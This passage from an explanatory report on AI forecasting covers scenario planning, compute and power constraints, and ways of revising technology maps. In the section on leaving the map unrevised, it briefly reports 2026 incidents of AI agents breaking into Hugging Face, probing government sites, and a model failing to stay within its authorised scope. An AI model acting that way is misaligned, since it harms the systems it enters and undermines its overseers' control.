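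Scoblic and Tetlock accept the scenario planners' point that forecasters cannot say how far China will threaten American interests over the coming decades, because nobody can define a threat or an interest precisely enough. A question passes their proposed "clairvoyance test" if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes, unlike "Will I fall in love?"

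But they think leaving out probabilities also does harm. A vivid story can make people think a war with China starting with a clash in the Taiwan Strait is more likely than a war with China from any cause, which is impossible. And if a set of scenarios covers everything from China's triumph to its collapse, officials may be unable to act on it.

Their solution is to give probabilities to clusters of short-term questions rather than to the long-term scenario. For a RAND scenario in which China dominates the world by 2050, they suggested asking whether China would control the disputed island of Itu Aba at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its state television channel would have more African viewers than Voice of America. If forecasts for the whole cluster moved in the same direction, the United States could reconsider its strategy before any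 of the events had happened. Precise questions make it harder for people to see only what they expect, and a varied cluster keeps one striking event from counting for too much.

This is a good reply to the objection that nobody can put odds on a whole world in 2050, but somebody still has to judge what each answer implies about the distant scenario. The growth question also shows that a cluster can easily include a weak signpost. China's economy grew by about 5% in 2023, but growth above 10% was so unlikely that failing to reach it gave almost no evidence about whether China would be dominant in 2050.

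In the fixed-map procedure, planners assign probabilities to the trajectories and events, but they don't need to assign any to the stories they write about them. The trajectory weights are the most open to criticism because they concern technology several years ahead. A planner can address some of this criticism by using ranges. Suppose forecasters will say only that the chance of a limit is 5–15% with slow progress, 15–35% with continued progress and 30–70% with accelerating progress. With the original weights, the total chance is then between 13% and 32%. That is precise enough to decide on a precaution that is worth taking if the chance is above 5%, but not on one that is worth taking only if it is above 25%.

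Sarma and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, rather than debate precise probabilities. Planners can follow this advice and still ask conditional questions. The ministry can learn from the gap between 10% and 50% that its plans should depend on AI progress, even if neither figure is accurate to within several points.

### Questions that never resolve

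If the ministry asks about 30 events under each of three trajectories, 60 of the 90 questions will never have an answer, because only one trajectory can happen. RAND's question about rebuilding Russian forces has the same weakness, since nobody can score it unless the fighting in Ukraine ends.

Forecasters who want a good score therefore have less reason to work on unlikely conditions. Under the original weights, an answer about accelerating progress is a third as likely to count as one about continued progress. Yet the unlikely trajectory may be the one the planner most needs to understand, as in the example of a limit combined with high unemployment.

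Errors in a forecast for one scenario can also stay hidden if that scenario doesn't happen. Suppose two forecasters agree about slow and continued progress, but one gives a limit a 50% chance under accelerating progress and the other gives it 5%. Their overall probabilities are 23% and 16%. If AI progress continues at its present pace, they will receive the same score, and nobody will learn which forecaster understood accelerating progress better.

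The ministry could pay forecasters for the quality of their reasons as well as their scores, and choose people who have done well on ordinary questions. It could also add conditions that resolve within months, such as whether a particular AI system will pass a particular test by June 2027. This would build a record of conditional forecasting, though mostly about small steps in technology rather than the large jumps that are hardest to imagine.

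A trajectory also needs a boundary that people can still measure when they judge the outcome. Sarma and colleagues say that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, when the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. A boundary that depends on one test from 2026 might be useless by the end of 2028. The ministry should name a panel in advance to decide which trajectory has occurred, and specify what evidence the panel may use if the original test fails.

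The order of dates can also cause problems. The ministry defined its trajectories by the state of AI at the end of 2028 and asked about a limit in 2029 or 2030, so it will know which condition has been met before the event can happen. If it had asked about 2027 instead, forecasters would have had to imagine how politicians would react to progress that had not yet occurred.

### Economic outcomes hidden in the trajectories

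The descriptions of the trajectories should say what AI can do and leave everything else to the people forecasting economic and political events. This is easy to get wrong:

| Description of the trajectory | What it assumes | A better description |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most office work | Firms have bought the systems, and governments allow their use | AI can complete 80% of a standard set of office tasks without help |
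| Everyone has access to AI experts | Computing is cheap and companies sell their best systems widely | AI matches experts on a standard set of projects |
| AI stalls after investors lose confidence | There has been a financial crash | AI cannot reliably finish a month-long project without help |

An economist who is told that AI does most office work already has much of the answer when she estimates unemployment. She might say 60%, but only 20% if she were told just that AI could do the work. With a trajectory weight of 0.15, that difference in wording would add 6 percentage points to the total.

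Official trajectories can have this problem too. The British government includes limits on computing power in its uncertainty about AI capabilities, so someone who used its slow trajectory to forecast chip shortages would have to check whether the trajectory already includes a shortage.

Cost is difficult to separate from capability. A system that can do an accountant's job but costs $1 million a day to run will not replace many accountants, so economists need some idea of running costs. The technology forecasters could state how much computing each task requires and let the economists forecast the price of computing.

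Even a well-written trajectory gives forecasters indirect information about the economy. AI may have accelerated partly because the government let data centres connect to the grid as fast as they liked, and such a government is less likely to impose a limit. Someone who thinks only about how voters would react to powerful AI could overestimate the probability of a limit. For the total to be right, forecasters have to consider what kinds of world would produce each trajectory as well as what would follow from it. The ministry should include this in the instructions, because many people will otherwise imagine today's country with better AI.

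## How do chips, electricity and capital enter the plan?

Planners can convert a shortage of electricity, chips or money into a delay on the technology map. They estimate how many AI chips the scarce resource allows and how much computing those chips can do in one training run. They then work out how long the shortage will delay developers in reaching the scale of training that a technology needs.

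### From gigawatts to a date

Suppose a company has one gigawatt of power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, for training its next model. The conversion takes four steps:

1. Nvidia rates its H100, a widely used accelerator (a chip specialised for AI), at 700 watts. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips, because it also has to run cooling and other equipment. At 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, one gigawatt runs about 700,000 of them.
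2. Each accelerator can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the planner assumes 35% utilisation.
3. A training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. Multiplying these figures gives about 2 × 10²⁷ operations.
4. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, as Epoch AI estimates. If only half the power is available, the company reaches any given scale later by the time this trend takes to double.

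The general formula is

delay in years = log(1 ÷ share of the resource that remains) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

A company with half the power would therefore be about five months late (log 2 ÷ log 5 = 0.43 years), and one with a fifth of the power would be a year late.

The result for one gigawatt is about four times the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, the largest training run in its summary. The summary also describes an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, which is close to the figure in the first step. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, from 2024, allows 1.7 kilowatts per H100 instead of 1.4. That would cut the number of accelerators to about 590,000 and add another six weeks, so the power per chip matters fairly little.

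The growth rate matters more. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks the largest single sites, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* tracks new capacity worldwide. Both have grown more slowly than training runs, so losing half of either would take longer to make up:

| What is growing | Recent growth | Delay from losing half |
|---|---|---|
| Computing in the largest training runs | Fivefold a year | 5 months |
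| Computing power of the largest data centre | Doubles every 7 months | 7 months |
| New AI computing capacity worldwide | Doubles every 9 months | 9 months |
| Power capacity of the largest data centre | Doubles every 10 months | 10 months |

Training runs have grown faster than data centres partly because companies ran them for longer and used a larger share of their computers for them. Both trends have limits, and once companies reach them, a planner should replace the fivefold rate with one of the slower rates.

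A company also needs chips and money, and the scarcest resource sets the limit. The New Carlisle site cost about $35 billion, or $50,000 for the equivalent of one H100. Suppose that the company in the example has $25 billion and that its supplier can get enough memory for 400,000 accelerators:

| Resource | Supply | Accelerators it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 gigawatt | 700,000 |
| Memory | Enough for 400,000 accelerators | 400,000 |
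| Capital | $25 billion | 500,000 |

The company can run 400,000 accelerators. If it loses half its power, it can still run 350,000, so the delay is about one month instead of five. A planner who added up separate delays for power, memory and capital would greatly overstate the total.

### Better algorithms and paying customers

The calculation omits algorithmic progress, which lets developers get the same performance from less computing and can shorten the delay. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate that better algorithms make training computation about 3.5 times as effective each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in computing, that makes effective computing grow 17.5-fold a year, so losing half the power delays progress by only three months.

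But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need computers. If experiments lose half their computing too, algorithmic progress slows. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues use, only experimental computing limits algorithmic progress, and the delay eventually returns to five months. The true delay is probably between three and five months, depending on how much researchers can discover without large experiments.

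The calculation also assumes that the company uses all its power for training. Epoch AI estimates that AI power use is split roughly equally between training, experiments and running models for users. Suppose a company has three gigawatts, one for each purpose, and loses half. If it keeps serving all its customers, only half a gigawatt remains for training and experiments. Split equally, that leaves training with a quarter of the power it had, and the delay is ten months. If the company protects training instead, the run finishes on time, but only half a gigawatt remains for customers and experiments.

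AI companies may find it hard to reserve computing capacity for training, because customers pay for the capacity used to run models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for running models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. Better chips and software help meet this demand. According to Epoch AI, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

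The last step is to change the map by delaying the technologies that a shortage affects. In the earlier map, an automated analyst needs both a memory system and a checking system. If only the memory system needs much larger training runs, and a shortage delays it by a year, the chance of having both systems by 2030 falls from 64% to 48%, and the analyst's median date moves from 2030 to 2031. A planner who delays everything on the map by a year assumes that every technology on it depends on larger training runs.

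### The International Energy Agency's four cases

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes the best-known scenarios for data-centre electricity. Its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, projects that consumption will rise from 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The 2030 figure is about 3% of the world's electricity, or a constant draw of about 108 gigawatts. Consumption by AI-focused data centres is projected to triple over the same period.

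These figures belong to the Base Case, which the IEA extends to around 1,200 TWh in 2035. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* describes three alternatives:

| Case | Main assumptions | Consumption in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Growth in line with industry projections for server shipments | About 1,200 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, stronger supply chains and more flexible siting and power supply | More than 1,700 TWh |
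| High Efficiency | The same demand for AI and digital services as in Base, but more efficient software, hardware and buildings | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, local bottlenecks and tight supply chains | About 700 TWh |

The three alternatives come from the IEA's 2025 work. In 2026 the IEA kept its central projection close to the 2025 one. It thought bottlenecks made very rapid growth before 2030 less likely, but saw more room for high growth afterwards.

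A planner can't put these totals directly into the first step of the power calculation. High Efficiency uses about a fifth less electricity than Base but delivers the same services, so AI progress need not be any slower. The planner should instead adjust the power needed per accelerator or per task. In Headwinds, much of the 500 TWh fall comes from customers wanting less AI rather than from scarce supply, so only the part caused by bottlenecks belongs in the calculation. The totals also include ordinary data centres that store files and run websites.

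### Epoch AI's limits to 2030

The 2024 analysis by Epoch AI asked whether training could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, which was its estimate of the trend at the time. It calculated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow:

| Constraint | What Epoch AI expected by 2030 | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 to 45 gigawatts for a run spread across several American sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
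| Chips | The equivalent of 20 million to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text or their equivalent in images and sound) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Unavoidable delays as each batch of data passes through the model | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits how quickly a training run can finish because training proceeds in sequence. Each batch of data must pass through more layers in a larger model, and enlarging the batches eventually helps little. Beyond that point, adding chips cannot make the run finish sooner.

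Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips.

Epoch AI estimated how much power one company could devote to a single AI training run in 2030. It projected that American data-centre capacity would grow from about 40 gigawatts in 2024 to 90 by 2030, then subtracted 60 for other uses, leaving 30 for AI. It guessed that the best-supplied company would hold a third of that and could devote 80% of its share to one run, or about 8 gigawatts. A run on the projected scale would need about 6 gigawatts. If the company had only 4 for the run, it could train at two-thirds of that scale. With scale growing fourfold a year, it would reach the projected scale about three and a half months late.

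With the H100 figures used above, the same run would need more than 90 gigawatts. Epoch AI gets a much lower figure by assuming that hardware will become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic will double efficiency again, and runs will last three times as long as the 72 days Meta spent training Llama 3.1. A planner looking at 2030 therefore has to forecast chip efficiency and the length of training as well as the power supply.

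Epoch AI has since published both faster trends and reasons to expect a slowdown. It now estimates that the computing used for training grows fivefold a year. The largest data centre it tracks had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026. In April 2025 it projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts in June 2030, as PYMNTS reported in *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. If the record for data centre power kept doubling every ten months from New Carlisle's 1.1 gigawatts in March 2026, it would pass 9 gigawatts in late 2028.

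Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the main argument for a slowdown. Companies can rent a few chips immediately, but usually need one to two years to build a data centre and four to five to build an advanced chip factory. The 2025 article estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Investors who want to see returns from one expansion before paying for the next must therefore wait longer each time. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030.

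The evidence since then is mixed. Quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI finds no statistically significant slowdown within the period since 2024. The 2025 article expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but by mid-2026 Epoch AI listed it for January 2028, with the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s. This is weak evidence because the site could still be late.

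Leading AI companies also have some room to grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of it in 2025, according to Epoch AI. But going from a quarter of the total to all of it would only quadruple their computing, which is less than one year's growth at the fivefold rate.

### Power, chips and money in late 2026

Grid connections are slow, and the queues for them are a poor guide to future computing capacity because much of what is queued will not be built. In Texas, large projects waiting for a connection, mainly data centres, had a combined demand of more than 230 gigawatts in January 2026, up from 63 gigawatts in December 2024. The state's record demand is 85 gigawatts.

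Some American developers plan to burn natural gas on site instead. The IEA expects around 15 to 27 gigawatts of such capacity by 2030, mostly in the United States, but only about a fifth of the projects had started clearing land or building. A one-gigawatt site needs 1.3 to 1.7 gigawatts of generating capacity, because reliable power requires spare generators. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and on-site power may be no faster than waiting for the grid.

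High-bandwidth memory, which AI accelerators need to move data quickly, is also scarce, and the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Chip supply is nevertheless still growing. According to Epoch AI, the Google AI chips that the chip designer Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had the combined computing power of about 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the previous quarter.

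American export controls restrict China's access to the most advanced AI chips, so China can have enough electricity and still lack computing power. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates its computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The capacity of the largest data centre doubles every seven months, which puts Horinger about 27 months behind. Delaying China's whole technology map by 27 months would be a mistake, because Epoch AI lists a larger Alibaba site at Zhangbei, with the equivalent of 130,000 H100s, and a developer can also train one model across several sites.

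Capital spending by the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise by another 75% in 2026, to more than $700 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### If investors withdraw

In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies that rely on lenders may have to stop building when markets fall, while those using their own cash can continue. The IEA therefore expects the growth of data centres to depend on market sentiment, interest rates and the returns investors expect.

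Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of limits to scaling did not cover this risk because it considered only what was technically feasible. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* later listed a change in investor sentiment as one of the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend. In August 2026, after studying Anthropic's plans, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But Anthropic's revenue had been growing extremely fast, so its ability to raise money is little evidence that weaker borrowers could do the same.

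When investment falls, the computers that companies have already installed remain. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing, 60 of them added in the past year, and purchases normally grow 2.5-fold a year. Next year's purchases would be 150 units, for a total of 250. If investors instead buy half as much as last year, they add 30 units and the total rises to 130, about nine months behind the trend. AI developers with money left might even gain for a while if failing companies rented out their computers cheaply.

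Whitfill and colleagues provide a way to turn slower growth in computing into later AI capabilities. They use METR's measure of task length. In their model, task length depends on training computing and algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments that also need computing. Both task length and research computing grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, from which they derive a simple rule:

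future growth in task length = future growth in computing × (past growth in task length ÷ past growth in computing)

Growth here means the growth rate on a logarithmic scale. If that rate halves for computing, it also halves for task length, which then doubles every 14 months instead of every seven.

They applied the rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing keeps growing but more slowly from about 2028. AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because AI has further to go when the slowdown begins. AI has advanced quickly since they wrote, so the 2029 baseline may now be too late. The estimated delays may also be too long, since AI could get closer to these capabilities before growth in computing slows.

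An investment crash could be more abrupt. Suppose computing stops growing for a year and then either returns to its former growth rate or grows at half that rate. Applying the rule by Whitfill and colleagues gives these waiting times from the start of the crash:

| Increase in task length that a technology needs | No crash | One-year stop, then former growth | One-year stop, then half the growth rate |
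|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 14 months | 26 months | 40 months |
| 16-fold | 28 months | 40 months | 68 months |
| 64-fold | 42 months | 54 months | 96 months |

If growth recovers fully, every technology in the table arrives a year late. If it does not, the delays range from about two years for the nearest technology to four and a half for the furthest. A planner considering an investment crash therefore has to specify the recovery as well as the fall.

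These delays are probably too long for the year without growth, because the rule describes what happens after algorithmic progress has adjusted to the supply of computing, and researchers would keep finding improvements for a while with the machines they had. The evidence for the rule is also limited. Whitfill and colleagues checked one of its implications on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that task length rose with training computing at a similar rate in both. The fit was good but flattened somewhat at the top, and they do not consider it decisive. Their model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more computers.

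A crash would take time to affect the supply of computing, because companies would probably finish many of the data centres already under construction. A fall in investment in 2027 might not greatly reduce supply until 2028 or 2029. Recovery would also be slow, because a developer that had cancelled a site would need another year or two to build one once funding returned.

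## When does holding the technology map fixed mislead?

Holding the technology map fixed is not a mistake in itself, even though recessions, wars and laws can all change the course of AI. For a technology T and an event E, probability theory gives

P(T and E) = P(T) × P(E given T) = P(E) × P(T given E)

A planner can forecast either the technology or the event first and get the same answer. But a fixed technology map misleads when forecasters treat the two as independent although one affects the other, when nobody revises the map after the event has happened, or when the event is a policy that the planner might adopt and that would change the technology.

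### Treating dependent events as independent

Suppose forecasters give an AI milestone a 50% chance by 2030 and a chip-supply shock, such as a blockade of Taiwan, a 10% chance. They think the shock would cut the milestone's chance to 20%. A planner who ignores the dependence multiplies 50% by 10% and gets a 5% chance of both. The true figure is 10% × 20%, or 2%. The other combinations change too:

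| | Assuming independence | With the dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Shock and milestone | 5% | 2% |
| Shock, no milestone | 5% | 8% |
| No shock, milestone | 45% | 48% |
| No shock, no milestone | 45% | 42% |

A company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres should worry most about a shock occurring without the milestone being reached. It would pay more for chips and never get the product it was counting on to repay the loan. If its planners assumed that the shock and the milestone were independent, they would put the chance of this outcome at 5% instead of 8%.

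The fixed-map procedure can produce the correct figures, but only if forecasters estimate the chance of a blockade twice, once assuming that AI reaches the milestone and once assuming that it does not. The right answers are 4% and 16%. They differ because reaching the milestone is evidence that no blockade took place, even though it does nothing to prevent one. A political analyst who thinks only about whether AI progress would provoke China may well answer 10% both times, which brings back the original error.

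It is easier to ask about causes first and effects second. AI experts can estimate the milestone's chance with a shock (20%) and without one (about 53%), and the planner can calculate the 4% and 16% from those. The planner has to go back to the AI experts for any event that affects AI more than AI affects it, which loses some of the effort saved by dividing the work. Dates also matter, because a blockade that begins in 2029 cannot have delayed a milestone reached in 2028.

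### Leaving the map unrevised

If the blockade happens, the chance of reaching the milestone drops from 50% to 20%, and every plan that still uses 50% is out of date. Holding the map fixed makes sense for a few weeks while a group of forecasters answers a list of questions. Holding it fixed for a year is much riskier, as events in the summer of 2026 showed.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after further incidents.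 It will resume only once it is confident it has additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

The August pauses would not have justified a new map. Even if all AI progress had stopped for two weeks, every later technology would have arrived about two weeks late, far less than the uncertainty in any of the dates. The September pause is harder to account for because its length depends on safeguards. But one company's pause delays the best available AI only until a rival catches up. If the company leads by two months and its rival keeps going, the delay is at most about two months, however long the pause lasts. If every leading company paused, the delay would have no such limit.

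OpenAI also shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model still exists, so a map of what customers can buy should change, but a map of what AI can do should not. A hospital or bank that had planned around the release would have to revise its dates.

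These pauses happened because the systems had become capable enough to cause trouble. Rapid progress therefore makes a pause more likely, which makes further rapid progress less likely. A forecaster who extends a fast trajectory to 2030 without allowing for pauses will probably give that trajectory too much weight.

### Forecasts that assume no interruption

Some forecasters deliberately leave out pauses in AI development. The AI Futures Project made its August 2026 forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as technically feasible. A government-ordered halt would not prove these forecasts wrong, because their condition would no longer hold.

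A planner can still use such a forecast, but has to adjust it first. Suppose it gives a milestone a 35% chance by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2029. The planner thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that costs a full year. If it comes, the 2028 figure applies a year later, so the chance by the end of 2029 is

(0.7 × 50%) + (0.3 × 35%) = 45.5%

This adjustment would be wrong for a forecast that already allows for pauses, because it would count them twice. Expert surveys and prediction markets often combine forecasts that allow for interruptions, such as a war, with forecasts that assume uninterrupted progress. Whoever makes the map should state which interruptions its dates allow for.

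### How fast a map ages

Technology maps also become outdated without any dramatic event, because AI progresses faster or slower than forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Adding more experts to a panel would not correct an error that most of them share.

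An error in a shared assumption also shifts every date that depends on it, and later dates shift more. Suppose forecasters assume that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months, but it actually doubles every four. A technology one doubling away arrives three months early, which looks like a minor miss, but a technology five doublings away arrives after 20 months instead of 35. A planner who sees the first technology arrive early and corrects only that date will still expect the second 15 months too late.

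Survey forecasts can change for reasons other than new information about AI. Sarma and colleagues report that the forecast date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier between consecutive surveys, from 2164 to 2116. They also note that rewording a question without changing the definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. A planner should therefore compare only answers to identically worded questions, and treat a shift of a few years as weak evidence.

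One way to decide when a revision is worth the effort is to agree on triggers in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider any assumption of slow progress if AI systems complete multi-week software projects without help. An organisation could keep its annual review and also revise the map whenever a trigger occurs. In the blockade example, a planner might decide that any event expected to change the probability of a main milestone by 10 percentage points calls for a new map. A blockade would easily meet that threshold, but a year without one would not, because it would raise the probability by only a point or two.

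### Policies that would change the technology

The energy ministry's forecasts of a limit on data-centre grid connections illustrate the third case. Accelerating progress had a weight of 15% and contributed 7.5 percentage points of the 22.75% chance of a limit. If someone learns only that parliament has imposed a limit, the chance that progress is accelerating rises from 15% to 33% (7.5 ÷ 22.75). The limit is a sign of accelerating progress even though its own effect on AI, if any, would be to slow it down.

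To judge the policy, the ministry needs a separate estimate of what would happen to AI if it imposed the limit deliberately. Suppose the country hosts a large share of the world's data centres, and AI experts think a limit imposed in 2027 would change the weights like this:

| Trajectory | Chance of high unemployment | Weight without the limit | Weight with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
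| Continued | 10% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Accelerating | 40% | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Overall chance of high unemployment | | 12.5% | 9.9% |

With a fixed map, the ministry would use the same weights in both columns and find no effect on unemployment. It would count what the limit costs data-centre companies but miss one of the main reasons for imposing it. A fixed map would also make a subsidy for AI research look harmless to office workers, because the analysis would leave out the possibility that the subsidy brings forward the systems that replace them. A fixed map is even less suited to assessing a rule that requires companies to pause training, since the rule's purpose is to change the pace of AI.

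Holding the map fixed works for many policies. A retraining scheme or a law on liability for wrong diagnoses may change how people use AI without much affecting when it arrives. The size of the country matters too. If Portugal restricted data centres, developers would build them elsewhere and the global map would barely change, but an American restriction could change it a great deal. The ministry can ask one AI expert whether a policy would plausibly shift the main dates by more than a few months, and keep the map fixed if not.

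### What climate researchers do

Climate researchers also had to combine a technical forecast with forecasts of society. Physicists who run climate models need to know how much greenhouse gas will be in the air, and that depends on population, economic growth, energy and policy. If the physicists had waited for economists to finish their scenarios, each round of research would have taken many years.

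*A new scenario framework for Climate Change Research* (van Vuuren, Kriegler and colleagues, 2014) describes a matrix that separates radiative forcing from social development. One axis has pathways for radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences trap, measured in watts per square metre. The well-known pathways reach 2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5 watts by 2100. The other axis has five shared socio-economic pathways, which describe how societies might develop without new climate policy. One has sustainable development, for example, and another has rival regions with slow growth and little cooperation. Physicists can therefore study how 4.5 watts would affect the climate while economists study which societies might reach that level.

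Modellers then test the cells by taking one society and looking for climate policies that would bring it to a given level of forcing. In *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and their energy, land use, and greenhouse gas emissions implications*, Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues (2017) found that no model could bring the world of rival regions down to 2.6 watts, because countries cooperated too little and too late. Only the society with rapid growth based on fossil fuels reached 8.5 watts. A combination is called infeasible when the models find no solution under their assumptions, so it may still be possible in the real world.

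An AI planner could build a similar matrix by crossing slow, continued and accelerating progress with, say, normal trade, a long chip embargo and a deep recession. The planner can test some of the nine cells by calculating the effects of power and chip limits. A developer that loses half its power is only months behind, so progress could still accelerate. A year with no growth in computing, followed by growth at half the old rate, could delay a distant technology by more than four years, which makes accelerating progress by 2030 very hard to believe. The planner should then discard that cell or explain what made up for the lost computing.

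The analogy is limited because physicists know fairly well how carbon dioxide warms the planet, while AI researchers have no comparable theory that connects computing power with the ability to run a company or discover a drug. An embargo that rules out one kind of AI progress might leave another possible. Feasibility in the AI matrix would therefore depend much more on judgment.

Events can also change AI development faster than they change the climate. Carbon dioxide accumulates over decades, so a single unusual year hardly changes the total. In 2020 the pandemic cut emissions sharply, yet the concentration in the air still rose. In AI, a single event can change a developer's schedule within weeks. Climate researchers' basic socio-economic pathways leave out one feedback, the damage that warming does to economic growth, which is already a serious simplification for pathways that run to 2100.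 An AI planner who leaves out the effect of events on technology may have to correct the omission within a year.

### Multiplying the technical steps by the chance of avoiding disasters

Forecasters can also put wars, laws and recessions into the technology forecast itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) do this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They define transformative AGI as roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less, which is a much higher bar than an expensive system with superhuman abilities. They give a probability to each of ten steps, assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded:

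| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Problems caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
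| War does not derail it | 70% |
| A pandemic does not derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% |

The probabilities of the five technical steps multiply to about 1.1%, and the probabilities of avoiding the five disasters multiply to 38%, which gives 0.4% overall. One of those disasters is a severe depression. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put its chance at about 0.5% a year, or 10% over 20 years, and assume that about half of such depressions would derail progress.

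This method explicitly accounts for what the fixed map leaves out. A planner can see how much each event is assumed to matter and replace any figure she disagrees with. If only one depression in ten would derail AI, the 95% becomes 99% and the total stays at 0.4%. Removing all five disasters would raise it only to 1.1%. The total is low mainly because of the technical steps, especially the 16% for running costs. For a planner who gives the technical steps a combined 50% chance, the same five disasters would matter much more, cutting the total from 50% to 19%.

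Many critics object to the length of the chain. Forecasters rarely feel certain enough to give a step more than 90%, yet ten steps at 90% multiply to just 35%, so splitting an outcome into more steps can make it look unlikely even if the forecaster has learned nothing new. But multiplication is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders insist that theirs are. For example, they say they would give massive growth in chips and power much less than 46% if they were not assuming that the earlier steps succeed.

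However, it is difficult to keep all those assumptions in mind. The 30% risk from war reflects how much the world depends on chips from Taiwan. But by that point in the chain, chip production has already grown massively, and probably in many more places, so a war over Taiwan would do less damage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept that their figure may rely too heavily on where chip factories are today. Similarly, a depression seems less likely in a world where nearly transformative AI is already adding to output.

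A long chain of conditions can also lead a forecaster to treat alternatives as requirements. Suppose a project succeeds if the total progress from five independent sources is above average, and each source is as likely to be above average as below it. The project has a 50% chance of success. If a forecaster requires every source to be above average, the estimate falls to about 3%. Critics think the AI estimate makes a mistake like this, because excellent algorithms could make up for expensive chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that their conditional probabilities already account for such connections.

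The chain also includes events that could stop AI but none that could put it back on schedule. A race between governments might bring in vast public funding, an expensive early AGI might invent cheaper chips, or an economic boom might pay for much faster research. One critic suggested giving each of these a 5% chance of putting AI back on schedule, which raises the total probability from 0.4% to about 14%. Even 1% each would raise it to about 3%. These chances may be too high, because it is harder to get AI back on schedule when it is decades behind than to stop it when it has nearly arrived. But the effect is so large that a planner who adds harmful shocks to a technology forecast should add helpful ones too.

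Unlike a fixed map, this method includes the effect of events on technology, but it gives up most of the detail and produces a single probability for a single date. A planner cannot tell from the 0.4% what the economy would look like in 2035, or which technologies would arrive even if the final goal were not reached. If one early assumption changes, planners may also have to recheck every later figure, whereas with a fixed map they can change the weights without having to answer the political questions again.

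### Modelling AI and the economy together

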